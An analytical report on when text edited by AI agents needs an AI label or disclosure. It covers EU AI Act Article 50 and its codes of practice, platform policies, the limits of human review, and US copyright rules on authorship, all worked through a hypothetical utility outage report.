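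Meaning also depends on the reader. If one of the 400 rewordings had changed "failed valve" to "faulty valve", most residents wouldn't have noticed, but the valve's manufacturer would have, because a valve can fail through age or misuse, whereas "faulty" suggests that it was defective. Punctuation can matter as much. An agent asked to correct the grammar could remove the commas from "Residents, who have private wells, kept their supply", which would change the utility's statement from one about all residents to one about only those with wells.

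These judgments require knowledge of the subject, but a provider has to make them automatically, for every output. A provider could easily avoid them by marking everything, since the exceptions lift the duty to mark minor edits but don't forbid marking them. The mark would then be as uninformative as a yes-or-no "Made with AI" label.

The exceptions matter most when a person wrote the first draft. They matter less in the outage case because the agent wrote version 1 from scratch. That version needed a mark from the start, and a light polish later doesn't make the text any less AI-generated.

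### The category that the EU dropped

The AI Act refers to content that AI has generated or manipulated and has no "AI-assisted" category, but a draft code of practice had one for three months. Independent experts wrote the code, with the Commission's support, as a set of voluntary measures to help companies comply with Article 50. In December 2025, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed that publishers sort the content they had to label into two classes and show the class in an icon.

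"Fully AI-generated" content was to mean content that a system had produced autonomously, with no authentic human material. "AI-assisted" content was to mean mixed content in which AI had affected the meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone or, in texts on matters of public interest, had a substantial impact on the content. Examples of AI-assisted content included human text rewritten by AI and texts in which AI had changed how events were described. Also included were "seemingly small AI-alterations" that change the context, such as removing background noise so that an interview seems to take place somewhere else.

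The missing "probably" would have fitted this list well, because it slightly changed the description of an event. The two classes worked less well. If a person rewrote one sentence of an agent's draft, the draft would no longer be free of human material, so it would seem to leave the first class even though the agent wrote almost all of it. Version 3 of the outage report would have been in the second class, along with a human essay that an agent had summarised. The icon would not have shown who worked on the text last.

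The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reported that the taxonomy had been "completely removed" from the draft of 5 March 2026. It gave only general reasons for the new draft: simplicity, flexibility and a lighter burden on companies. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) added that they had made everything that went beyond the Act voluntary and had left definitions and exceptions to the Commission's guidelines.

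The last of these reasons can't explain the change, because the experts had already left definitions and exceptions to the guidelines in December, when the taxonomy was still in place. The limits of the Act are a more likely explanation. Article 50(4) requires a publisher to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text, but not which of the two it did. *EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the revision as a move from a common taxonomy to requirements for the label. The newsletter aicentral objected in *What Counts as AI-Generated?* that the second draft, like the first, failed to settle when content becomes AI-generated in the sense that triggers disclosure. The lists of examples in the July guidelines have since partly settled this.

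The final code of 10 June 2026 has no taxonomy either. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) ask publishers to use an icon or label built around the letters "AI". They encourage but do not require a second layer with a word such as "generated" or "modified" and a note of what the AI system changed. Neither word suits version 3 of the outage report, because "generated" leaves out the engineer's part and "modified" suggests that the agent started from a human original.

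The final code no longer clearly requires a similar distinction in the hidden marks. The second draft required a file's metadata to distinguish content that AI had generated from content that AI had manipulated. The final code asks for information on "whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated", and a single mark for both seems to satisfy this.

Two other provisions of the final code affect edited text. Providers that sign it promise their best efforts to keep any metadata mark already in a file that a user supplies. If version 1 was a marked document and the engineer's software left the mark in place, the mark should survive into version 3, even if the readability edit was exempt. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it has to rely on a watermark. Providers may leave the watermark out of any text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, because watermarks are unreliable at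 that length. If someone asked a chatbot to shorten the sentence about the valve and it removed "probably", the edit would be substantial, but the output would be too short to need a watermark.

### Amazon, Meta and India

The AI rules Amazon introduced for self-published books in September 2023 depended on who first created the content. If an AI tool had created the text, images or translation, the book was "AI-generated" and the author had to tell Amazon, even after editing it substantially. If the author had created the content and used AI to refine it or check it for errors, it was "AI-assisted" and the author didn't have to tell Amazon.

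Amazon's rule gives nearly the opposite answers to the European rules. Translation is exempt from marking in the EU but counts as AI-generated at Amazon. The first draft of the EU code required a label on "AI-assisted" content, while Amazon requires no disclosure for it. Under Amazon's rule, the outage report is AI-generated because the agent wrote the first draft, regardless of the engineer's later edits. If the engineer had written the first draft, the report would have been AI-assisted even if the agent had then deleted "probably". Amazon's rule is easier to apply than the European one because authors know who wrote their first draft, but it doesn't account for how later edits changed the meaning.

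In 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, put a "Made with AI" label on images whose files carried a signal that someone had used an AI tool. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after slight retouching, because the signal was the same for removing a speck of dust as for inventing a scene. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was less accusatory but also less informative. In September it moved the label into a menu for images that AI had only edited, and kept it in plain view for images that AI had generated. This did more to solve the problem, although heavily manipulated photographs also count as edited, so their labels moved into the menu too.

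India's rules are closer to the European ones. In February 2026 the government amended its information technology rules to require labels on synthetic audio and visual content. The amendment excludes routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it doesn't materially alter the substance, context or meaning. That condition doesn't mention style, so an edit that affects only style is more likely to be exempt than in the EU. The Indian rule doesn't cover plain text, but its wording would suit the outage report quite well. It would exempt the 400 rewordings if they kept the meaning, but not the deletion, even though the agent made it in good faith.

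### Many exempt edits in a row

All these exemptions assess one edit at a time, but a text that goes back and forth between a person and an agent may receive dozens. Suppose the utility asks the agent for a light polish on ten days, and each time the agent changes 5% of the words, picked at random. After ten rounds, the agent has changed about 40% of the words (1 − 0.95¹⁰), roughly as much as the single readability edit did, although each round looked like standard editing.

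Meaning can drift in the same way. On the first day the agent changes "probably" to "most likely", which few people would call a substantial change. Later it changes that to "evidently", which is a little stronger. Later still it cuts "evidently" as filler, and the report now states the cause as fact. An overseer who compared each version only with the one before might approve every step.

This resembles the sorites paradox, but it would arise even if the law defined "substantial" precisely. If each edit may move a text by at most a distance *t*, then *n* edits can move it as far as *n* × *t* from where it started without any single edit breaking the rule. The changes can add up because the second exception in Article 50(2) compares an output with "the input data provided by the deployer", and on the tenth day that input is the text as the agent left it on the ninth, rather than the original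 text.

The gap is narrower if the agent does all its work in one session. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent's intermediate processing steps are not outputs that need marks. If the utility gives the agent version 2 once and the agent revises it ten times before returning it, the natural comparison is between version 2 and the returned text. Ten separate requests could produce the same final text without being covered by the rule. That difference is hard to justify from a reader's point of view.

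The marks probably won't reveal the drift either. The Commission doesn't require providers to keep a full history of a text's changes. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record what kinds of operations an AI system performed, but recommend combining several operations into one marker for simplicity. That is sensible when a photo editor crops and sharpens a picture in one go, but if a report is polished ten times, it could hide the number of rounds.

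### Comparing with the last human version

A natural remedy is for the publisher to compare the final text with the last human version, rather than comparing each AI edit with the text just before it. All the agent's changes since that human version would then count as one edit. In the outage report, the publisher would compare version 3 with version 2 and see that "probably" was missing, whether the agent removed it in one pass or three.

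Providers would find this comparison difficult, because the last human version may never have passed through their system, or may have done so weeks earlier. A utility might also use one company's agent for drafting and another's for polishing. But the utility has all the versions, so the comparison works better as a rule for publishers than as an addition to Article 50(2).

The comparison would also be easy to abuse if "human version" meant any version that a person had touched. An employee could open version 3, correct one typo and save it as version 4. Version 4 would then be the last human version, and a comparison starting from it would not show the deletion. This could happen by accident, because people often fix typos. The starting point should therefore be the last version that a named person approved, which for the outage report is still version 2.

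Even then, the comparison shows only what the agent did after the approval. Version 2 contains 700 words from the agent's first draft, and none of them would appear as a change. That is acceptable for finding claims that no person has approved. If readers want to know whether AI helped to write the report at all, the publisher also has to go back to version 1.

The text can still drift slowly even if the engineer approves every round. Each approved version becomes the new starting point, and an engineer who sees only the latest changes may let "most likely" become "evidently", forgetting that the text once said "probably". The utility could reduce this risk by also showing the engineer the first version that a person approved. Whether the engineer then catches the change depends on how carefully they read before signing.

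## Human review and responsibility for the final version

Many publishers would say that a text needs no AI label once a competent person has checked it and someone takes responsibility for it. Newspapers don't tell readers which paragraphs a reporter drafted and which an editor rewrote, because they take responsibility for the whole article. An AI agent could count as one more drafter whose work somebody checks. The EU largely accepted this reasoning in Article 50(4) of the AI Act, its rule on visible labels for published text.

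### Texts that need a label

Since 2 August 2026, a deployer such as the water utility has had to disclose AI's part in any AI-generated or AI-manipulated text it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless an exception applies. Readers must be able to see the label without clicking anything or using a special tool.

The European Commission's guidelines define these terms broadly. A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. A memo on the utility's internal network therefore doesn't count. The text also has to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include public services, public health and consumer safety, and may be purely local. The Commission's examples include a weather institute's AI-generated storm warning and an article on diets and disease in which AI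 altered only some parts. Fantasy novels and most advertising fall outside the rule. The outage report clearly falls within it because it tells residents why a public service failed.

### The two conditions for leaving the label out

A publisher can omit the label if it meets both conditions in points 133 to 138 of the guidelines. The first is human review or editorial control. Human review means "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and it must at least include checking the facts. The utility's engineer could do this review, but a press officer who knew nothing about valves probably couldn't. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually uses the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. It also includes fact-checking, so it isn't easier to meet than human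 review.

The second condition is that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The public must be able to find their identity and contact details easily. The utility can take this role, so the engineer's name doesn't have to appear on the report.

It makes sense to require both human review and someone to take responsibility for the final version. If a utility took responsibility for a report that nobody had reviewed, residents could blame the utility for an error, but no one would have tried to find it. Review by an engineer wouldn't be enough either, because if nobody took responsibility, residents would have no one to hold to account for what the engineer missed.

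Spell-checking does not meet the first condition, and neither does an editorial policy that exists only on paper, a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the substance, or automated review. If one AI system writes an article, another reviews and edits it, and a person then checks only the grammar, the article needs a label. But an AI-generated safety warning doesn't need one if a public official approves it and the agency takes responsibility. This is the Commission's closest example to the outage report, though the official would presumably have to check the facts as well.

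Some evidence supports excluding automated review. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, tested two AI checkers on replies that a language model had drafted for patients of Stanford Health Care. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts recorded 102 errors. The better checker, which had access to clinicians' answers to similar messages, identified 59 of those errors and reported 75 others that the physician had not. Newer systems may do better, but under the guidelines even a very accurate AI reviewer couldn't replace the human one.

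### AI changes after sign-off

Under point 136, if an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after editorial sign-off, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated or manipulated. Any substantive AI change at that stage voids the exception, however thorough the earlier review was. Two publishers could therefore do the same amount of human work on a text but have different duties because they did it in a different order.

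Version 1 of the outage report would need a label because nobody had reviewed it. Version 2 would not, as long as the engineer who corrected the cause also checked the facts in the 700 words kept from the draft. Version 3 needs a label because the agent deleted "probably" after the sign-off, which changed the report's claim about the cause. The utility is still responsible for the publication, but no person has reviewed the version that residents read.

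Suppose the utility had reversed the last two steps. The agent writes its 1,000-word draft and immediately rewords 400 of its own words to improve readability. The engineer then keeps 700 of the agent's words, writes 250 new ones, corrects the cause and signs off on the result. This report needs no label. The word "probably" also stays in, because the engineer adds it after the agent has finished.

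| Order of steps | Words published | Last typed by the agent | Label needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts, engineer edits and signs off, agent rewords | 949 | 84% | Yes |
| Agent drafts, agent rewords, engineer edits and signs off | 950 | 74% | No |
| Agent drafts, engineer edits, agent rewords, engineer reviews and signs off without changes | 949 | 84% | No |

A rule based on AI's share of the text would treat all three reports much the same. Under Article 50(4), the first and third can be identical word for word even though only one needs a label. That is reasonable if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has checked the text, but harder to defend if it is meant to tell them where the words came from.

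The order of steps may also be hard to prove later. Publishers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission has assessed as adequate, to show that they comply. A utility that signs the code needs a review policy and a named person or body with editorial responsibility, but it doesn't have to document the review of each text. Without such a record, a regulator might not be able to tell whether the engineer signed the text before or after the agent's last pass.

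### Whether a readability edit is substantive

The deleted "probably" makes version 3 a fairly easy case. If the agent had kept that word and made only the 400 rewordings, the answer would be less clear. Point 136 first refers to any AI modification or reformulation after sign-off, but then says that "substantive" interventions void the exception. The law firm Stephenson Harwood takes this to mean any "material" intervention, which doesn't settle whether the rewordings alone would void it.

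The nearest guide is the Commission's account of standard editing under Article 50(2), the rule on hidden marks. By analogy, swapping in 400 faithful near-synonyms would probably leave the exception intact. But the Commission wrote that passage for providers, and a cautious utility could treat any rewording after sign-off as requiring a label.

The utility also can't assume that an edit preserved the original meaning just because it asked only for better readability. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to simplify 800 sentences from radiology reports for patients. At least half of the sentences contained an expression of uncertainty, such as "suggests". Another model judged whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. Depending on the model, simplification changed the certainty of 12.5% to 26.8% of the sentences.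 Across simplification and paraphrasing, four of the five models increased the certainty of medical sentences more often than they reduced it.

Judging certainty is partly subjective, and the people Belem and colleagues recruited to check the method agreed only weakly with one another. Still, the judging model matched their average view better than a typical individual did. When the five models rewrote whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences, although the researchers had tested this measure less thoroughly. If the outage report has about 45 sentences, a readability edit would change the certainty of one or two at the same rate, and these could easily include the sentence about the valve.

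Repeated paraphrasing can change the certainty of more sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Better instructions only partly helped. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning and certainty of scientific findings and not to add unsupported content, the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the findings.

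Even a request to correct grammar can lead to substantive changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with edits by three language models. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections only. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edited essay still concluded that America was not ready, although the reason it gave now supported the opposite conclusion.

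The models in this experiment had also received an expert's advice on improving each essay, which may have encouraged them to go beyond grammar. The students had the same advice but changed less. The experiment measured meaning with a numerical summary of the whole essay, which may also partly reflect style.

The utility therefore has to look at what the agent changed, regardless of what the utility asked for. If the engineer goes through the 400 rewordings and the deletion and checks any facts they affect, that is a human review after the last AI edit. The guidelines don't say whether the engineer must reread the whole report, but reviewing the changes in context seems sufficient, since the rest hasn't changed since the engineer approved it.

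### The argument for the exception

The case for exempting reviewed text has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A competent person has reviewed the published version, and someone answers for it.
2. Such a review catches the errors that matter.
3. Readers care more about whether a text is accurate and who answers for it than about where its words came from.
4. So readers don't need an AI label on a reviewed text.

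The first premise is false for version 3, and under point 136 the exception does not apply in this kind of case. The third premise is plausible for an outage report, because residents want to know what went wrong and whom to complain to. It is less plausible for a newspaper column in which a politician sets out personal convictions. Article 50(4) also covers published opinions, so the politician could have an agent write the column, then review it carefully and publish it without a label. Some readers would feel misled even if every fact was correct.

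Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which is an empirical claim. If reviewers routinely miss serious errors, a signature gives readers much less assurance than they probably assume.

### How well people catch errors in AI drafts

Automation bias and anchoring are the two main reasons to expect reviewers to miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An engineer who starts from the agent's draft could be subject to both.

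In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways, producing 432 answers. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts for others, and told the model how to revise its draft for the rest. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing which method produced each one.

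When the doctors could edit a draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144 (23.6%). They spent an average of 28 seconds on each answer, compared with 52 seconds when writing from scratch. These figures alone don't show that they were careless, because a good draft needs no changes, and they did catch some serious mistakes. One doctor corrected a draft's claim that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. Another objected to advice to fast for six hours before surgery, when two would be enough.

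But the doctors also approved advice they disagreed with. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but left in a statement that they could do so after one week because it was "not completely wrong". An engineer who applied the same standard to the outage report could easily approve "caused by a failed valve", since the valve probably did cause the outage.

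Sharma and colleagues didn't plant errors in the drafts, so their experiment gives no miss rate. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology for clinical notes, comes closer, citing a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, about an eighth of the original level. This is good evidence that review can work well, but clinicians checking such a note can usually remember what they said, whereas an engineer may have to look up whether an agent's claim is true. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. An engineer rereading version 3 would see a grammatical sentence with no sign that "probably" had been removed.

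In a newsroom study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), creators used an AI tool to help turn journalism into short news videos. An editor found 15 major errors in the videos and attributed 11 to the tool. The creators had accepted these errors before filming. The result shows the value of a second reader who hadn't worked with the tool, but not what share of errors the creators missed, since the count includes only those that got through.

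Experiments with wrong AI advice can give clearer figures, though they test judgement rather than editing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and even among very experienced ones it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

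*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure from pathology, where experts judged whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above or below 25%. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in another 29. Time pressure didn't change how often the advice misled them, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

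These two results are closer than they look. The pathology figure is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI's advice was right, so it doesn't measure how often pathologists missed wrong advice. The pathologists also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them from anchoring. An engineer who edits an agent's draft usually reads it before forming their own view. The utility could have the engineer write down the likely cause from the inspection records before opening the draft.

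General training in AI may not be enough. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones.

The effort a correction takes may also affect whether people make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, but this tendency was weak. Attitudes to AI had a clearer effect, and people who viewed it favourably left more wrong labels uncorrected. Those who disliked it were more accurate overall but also "corrected" more labels that were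 already right.

Together, these findings support a weaker version of the second premise. A knowledgeable reviewer removes many errors, especially when checking against an independent source, but can miss a large share when a wrong answer is already on the page. The requirement to check facts is therefore the most valuable part of the exception, because the reviewer has to return to the evidence about the valve to meet it.

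### Errors in human drafts

A defender of the exception can reply that people miss errors in human drafts too, and nobody labels those drafts. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) draws its examples from published corrections to articles that people had written and proofread. It seems unfair to demand perfect review of an agent's draft if imperfect review is good enough for a human draft.

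The reply is a good one, because readers care how many errors remain in the published text. That number is the errors in the draft multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. If a colleague's draft contains ten errors and the engineer misses 30% of them, three remain. If an agent's draft contains four, the engineer could miss 60% and still leave fewer, 2.4 on average. But if the agent's draft also contained ten, six would remain.

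The ophthalmologists' answers give this reply some support. Harmful ratings were rare, but answers written from scratch received 14, compared with 7 for directly edited drafts and 5 for drafts the model revised on a doctor's instructions. The edited answers were also more accurate and complete on average. But the doctors' own answers were much shorter, and no colleague had reviewed them, so the results don't show how reviewing a human draft compares with reviewing an AI draft.

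Belem and colleagues, however, compared news versions of the same scientific findings and found that human-written ones changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, while those written by five AI models did so in 44.3% to 75.3%. They caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison, because journalists had their own editorial aims and may have known more about the research. The results suggest that an AI draft may need closer checking for lost uncertainty even if it contains fewer errors of other kinds.

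None of these studies compared how many of the same errors reviewers caught in a human draft and an AI draft. Experiments that vary only the label on identical work come closer, but they can't capture differences between the drafts themselves. For now, the reply shows that missed errors alone don't justify labelling every reviewed AI text, but it leaves open whether review works equally well for human and AI drafts.

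When a colleague drafts the outage report, at least one person has considered what caused the outage before the engineer reviews it, and the engineer can ask that person why the draft says "probably". When an agent drafts it, the engineer may be the first person to consider the cause. If the engineer then approves it in a hurry, the report contains no human judgement about the cause, even though a human has signed it. A miss rate would not measure this difference.

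## Human authorship and the copyright rule on disclosure

An engineer who approves an agent's draft takes responsibility for it but hasn't written it. This suggests another rule, that a text counts as AI-assisted once part of it has no human author. US copyright law has a well-developed version of this rule. It protects only what people create, and applicants must identify AI material.

### What applicants have to disclose

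In the United States, copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, but registering it with the Copyright Office brings practical benefits, including the ability to enforce the owner's rights in court. The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) issued guidance on AI in March 2023, after some applicants had named an AI system as author or co-author and others had mentioned one only in a title or acknowledgments. If a work contains more than a *de minimis* (negligible) amount of AI-generated material, the applicant has to disclose that material, disclaim it, and briefly describe what the human author contributed. The registration then covers only the rest of the work.

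The law firm Skadden's *Copyright Office Provides Guidance on the Registration of Works* (2023) explains how to judge whether AI-generated material is too minor to require disclosure. The applicant asks whether each AI-generated component, taken by itself, would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. To qualify, it must be independently created and show a modicum of creativity, the standard the Supreme Court set in *Feist* (1991). A comma that an AI system corrected wouldn't qualify, but a paragraph it wrote about the outage probably would. Because the test depends on creativity rather than length, the utility might not need to disclose an alphabetical list of 200 affected streets that an agent added.

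### Why prompts are not enough

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, a January 2025 report from the U.S. Copyright Office, considers how much a person must do to be the author of an AI system's output. Its argument about prompts is roughly as follows.

1. An author is the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression.
2. With the technology then available, prompts conveyed ideas but did not control how a system expressed them.
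3. So a person who only writes prompts is not the author of the output.

To illustrate the second premise, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood that the prompt requested. The system supplied the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

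According to the Copyright Office, rewriting a prompt many times doesn't make someone the author of the output, because each result is still left to chance and copyright depends on originality rather than effort. Choosing the best result doesn't make them the author either. The law professor Daniel Gervais compares this choice to walking into a gallery with an elephant at sunset in mind and finding a painting that fits. The visitor may have had the idea first but didn't paint the picture. By the same reasoning, signing off on the agent's words doesn't make the engineer their author.

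Some commenters objected that Jackson Pollock couldn't control exactly where his paint landed, yet his paintings had an author. The Office replied that authorship depends on how much control a person has, not on whether the result is predictable. Pollock chose the colours and the number of layers, and placed the paint with his own movements.

This is a good reply for the cat picture, but it makes the second premise depend on the tool and the request. The Office accepts that more controllable systems could change its conclusion, and some requests for text already leave little to the system. If the engineer tells the agent to insert the exact words "probably caused by a failed valve", the agent does little more than type them. The Office cites a case in which a man told a printer in detail how to rescale and reletter some maps, and the court held that the man, not the printer, was the author.

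Courts elsewhere may also give prompts more weight. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user as the author of an image made with Stable Diffusion, citing more than 150 prompts and the user's later adjustments. If disclosure depended on authorship, the same image could require disclosure in one country and not in another.

### Expression that people can still protect

A person can hold copyright in part of an AI output if expression they supplied remains visible in it. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a hand-drawn mask with flowers and asked for a realistic version. The Office registered the work, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the human drawing still perceptible in the result, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. Kashtanova had disclaimed the lighting and the realistic lips and nose.

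Copyright can also protect a creative selection or arrangement of AI material. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the U.S. Copyright Office protected the human-written text and the way it was combined with the pictures, but not the AI-generated pictures. Copyright can protect a person's changes to AI output too if they are creative enough, but it covers only what the person added.

### Thirty-five edits and hundreds of prompts

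*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is an image of a stained-glass face with a third eye. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, started with an AI-generated picture and edited it by inpainting, in which a person marks a region and the system fills it again. According to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025), Keirsey added roughly 35 AI edits, choosing each from several options. Invoke claimed copyright in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the pieces, but not in the pieces themselves.

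The Office refused the application in August 2024 but registered the work on 30 January 2025, after reviewing what Mondaq calls a "detailed workflow video" of how Keirsey made it. *Cheese and AI* (2025), on the Patry Copyright Blog, was sceptical because the original and final images look much alike and the changes took only ten minutes. The time taken shouldn't matter if effort doesn't count. The resemblance is a better objection, but it may only mean that the protection is narrow.

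Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in 2022 with hundreds of prompts to the image generator Midjourney, then revised the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the whole image, though it had told Allen that the final artwork showed new creative authorship. In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office's lawyers argue that Allen likely could have registered the work by disclaiming the underlying Midjourney image. They say the disclaimer gives courts and the public an accurate record of what an author contributed, and that the Office has registered thousands of works made with AI.

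In August 2025, Allen asked the federal court in Colorado to rule in his favour, and in January 2026 the Office asked it to rule against him. The latest entry in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a page that tracks the case, is from 20 January 2026 and reports no ruling. The case appears to have remained undecided in late 2026. A separate case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, ended on 2 March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Stephen Thaler had described his image as the work of a machine acting autonomously, so the outcome is of little help in judging works that people and AI systems make together.

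Keirsey also used prompts, which raises the question of why his 35 edits counted for more than Allen's hundreds of attempts. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) argues that the law shouldn't distinguish prompting from inpainting, and should ask only whether someone made a minimally creative selection or arrangement by any means. In practice, though, inpainting leaves the rest of the picture alone, so the person's choices accumulate, whereas a new prompt may replace everything. If an agent can change one sentence on request and leave the others untouched, choices made through prompts can accumulate in the same way. It is therefore better to ask how much of the result the person determined, whatever tool they used.

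### What the engineer wrote in version 3

In version 3 of the outage report, 149 of the engineer's 250 words remain. Copyright could protect whole passages in which the engineer made some creative choices about wording, but not individual words such as "valve" or "Tuesday".

| Part of version 3 | Words | Likely position under US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's unchanged words | 149 | Protected where they form sufficiently original passages |
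| The agent's replacements for the engineer's words | 100 | New words unprotected, but the engineer's sentence structure may survive |
| Words that began with the agent, reworded or not | 700 | Unprotected as AI-generated text |
| The engineer's selection and order of material | – | Protected if creative, and largely intact |
| The cause of the outage | – | Unprotected as a fact |

The second row resembles *Rose Enigma*. The agent swapped words one for one, so the engineer's sentences may still be recognisable. The engineer's decisions about which parts of the draft to keep and where to put the new passages also survive, because the agent didn't reorder anything. But these decisions may not have been creative, since an engineer who removes a paragraph because it is wrong is following the evidence.

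The corrected cause is the engineer's most useful contribution, but copyright doesn't protect it in either version. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that ideas and facts are not protectable. The engineer discovered or confirmed what happened to the valve but didn't create that fact, and a newspaper should be free to report it without asking the utility. Copyright could protect an original description of the failure, but "probably caused by a failed valve" is so short and plain that there is almost nothing to protect.

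To register version 3, the utility would have to disclose the AI material, since the agent's paragraphs would easily qualify for copyright if a person had written them. It would have to do the same for version 2, although that version needs no label under the EU's rule because the engineer reviewed it.

### A collective instead of an author

Copyright protects expression, so the engineer gets no credit under it for finding the cause. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, offer a broader account of who made something. They treat most AI outputs as the work of a collective rather than a single creator. In their account, the collective can include the user, the AI system and the people whose work trained it, and credit depends on the nature and significance of each contribution.

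They judge how significant a contribution is by several features. Relevance and non-redundancy are about how different the output would have been without the contribution, and control is about how precisely the contributor could steer the output. Originality, time and effort also count, as do leadership, which means pursuing a particular intention, and independence, which means working without detailed guidance. Directness affects how much the other features count, so a developer who built an AI system usually has little claim to any particular picture it makes. All the features come in degrees, none is necessary or sufficient on its own, and there is no sharp threshold for being a creator.

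In one of their examples, Jake types "cat on a mat" into Stable Diffusion and accepts the result. The system has a stronger claim to the picture than he does. Jill, a visual artist, starts from a sketch and guides the system through many versions towards an image she already has in mind, so the system is closer to a tool for her.

Khosrowi and colleagues answer the objection that software can't deserve credit at all with a variation in which Jake asks an artistic friend, Jana, to draw the cat. Jana would get credit, so it seems arbitrary to deny it to a system that contributes in a similar way. They also argue that the credit has to go to someone or something. The example shows that Jake shouldn't get all of it, but the rest need not belong to anyone, just as people can admire the shape of a pebble without crediting a maker.

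For the outage report, this account has the advantage of recognising factual contributions. Without the engineer's correction, the report would have given the wrong cause, so the correction is highly relevant. The deletion of "probably" is relevant for the same reason, although it took no originality or leadership. Non-redundancy is harder to apply. If any competent engineer would have made the same correction, this engineer's contribution looks replaceable, but residents still needed someone to make it. Khosrowi and colleagues also limit their analysis to what an AI system first delivers and leave later human editing for others to consider. Their features could help a utility decide what to put in a disclosure, but not when to make one, because they include no threshold.

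### Unequal credit for equal work

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company to imagine writing something for work with a partner. For 77 the partner was an AI system, and for 78 it was a colleague. Participants rated how they would divide authorship for different contributions. On the scale below, −3 means the participant is the sole author, 0 means equal authorship and 3 means the partner is the sole author.

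| Partner's contribution | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Improving readability and clarity | −2.04 | −1.63 |
| Checking facts | −1.95 | −1.72 |
| Adding new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writing an equal share | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writing the full text on request | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Participants gave the AI partner less credit than a human colleague in every row, though the gaps for checking facts and adding ideas could have been due to chance. For an equal share of the writing, they rated a colleague as a co-author on average, but an AI system as only a secondary author. They explained that people put in effort, direct the work and answer for it. One participant put the AI's share at no more than half if a person directed and reviewed its writing, but would make it the primary author if nobody reviewed the text.

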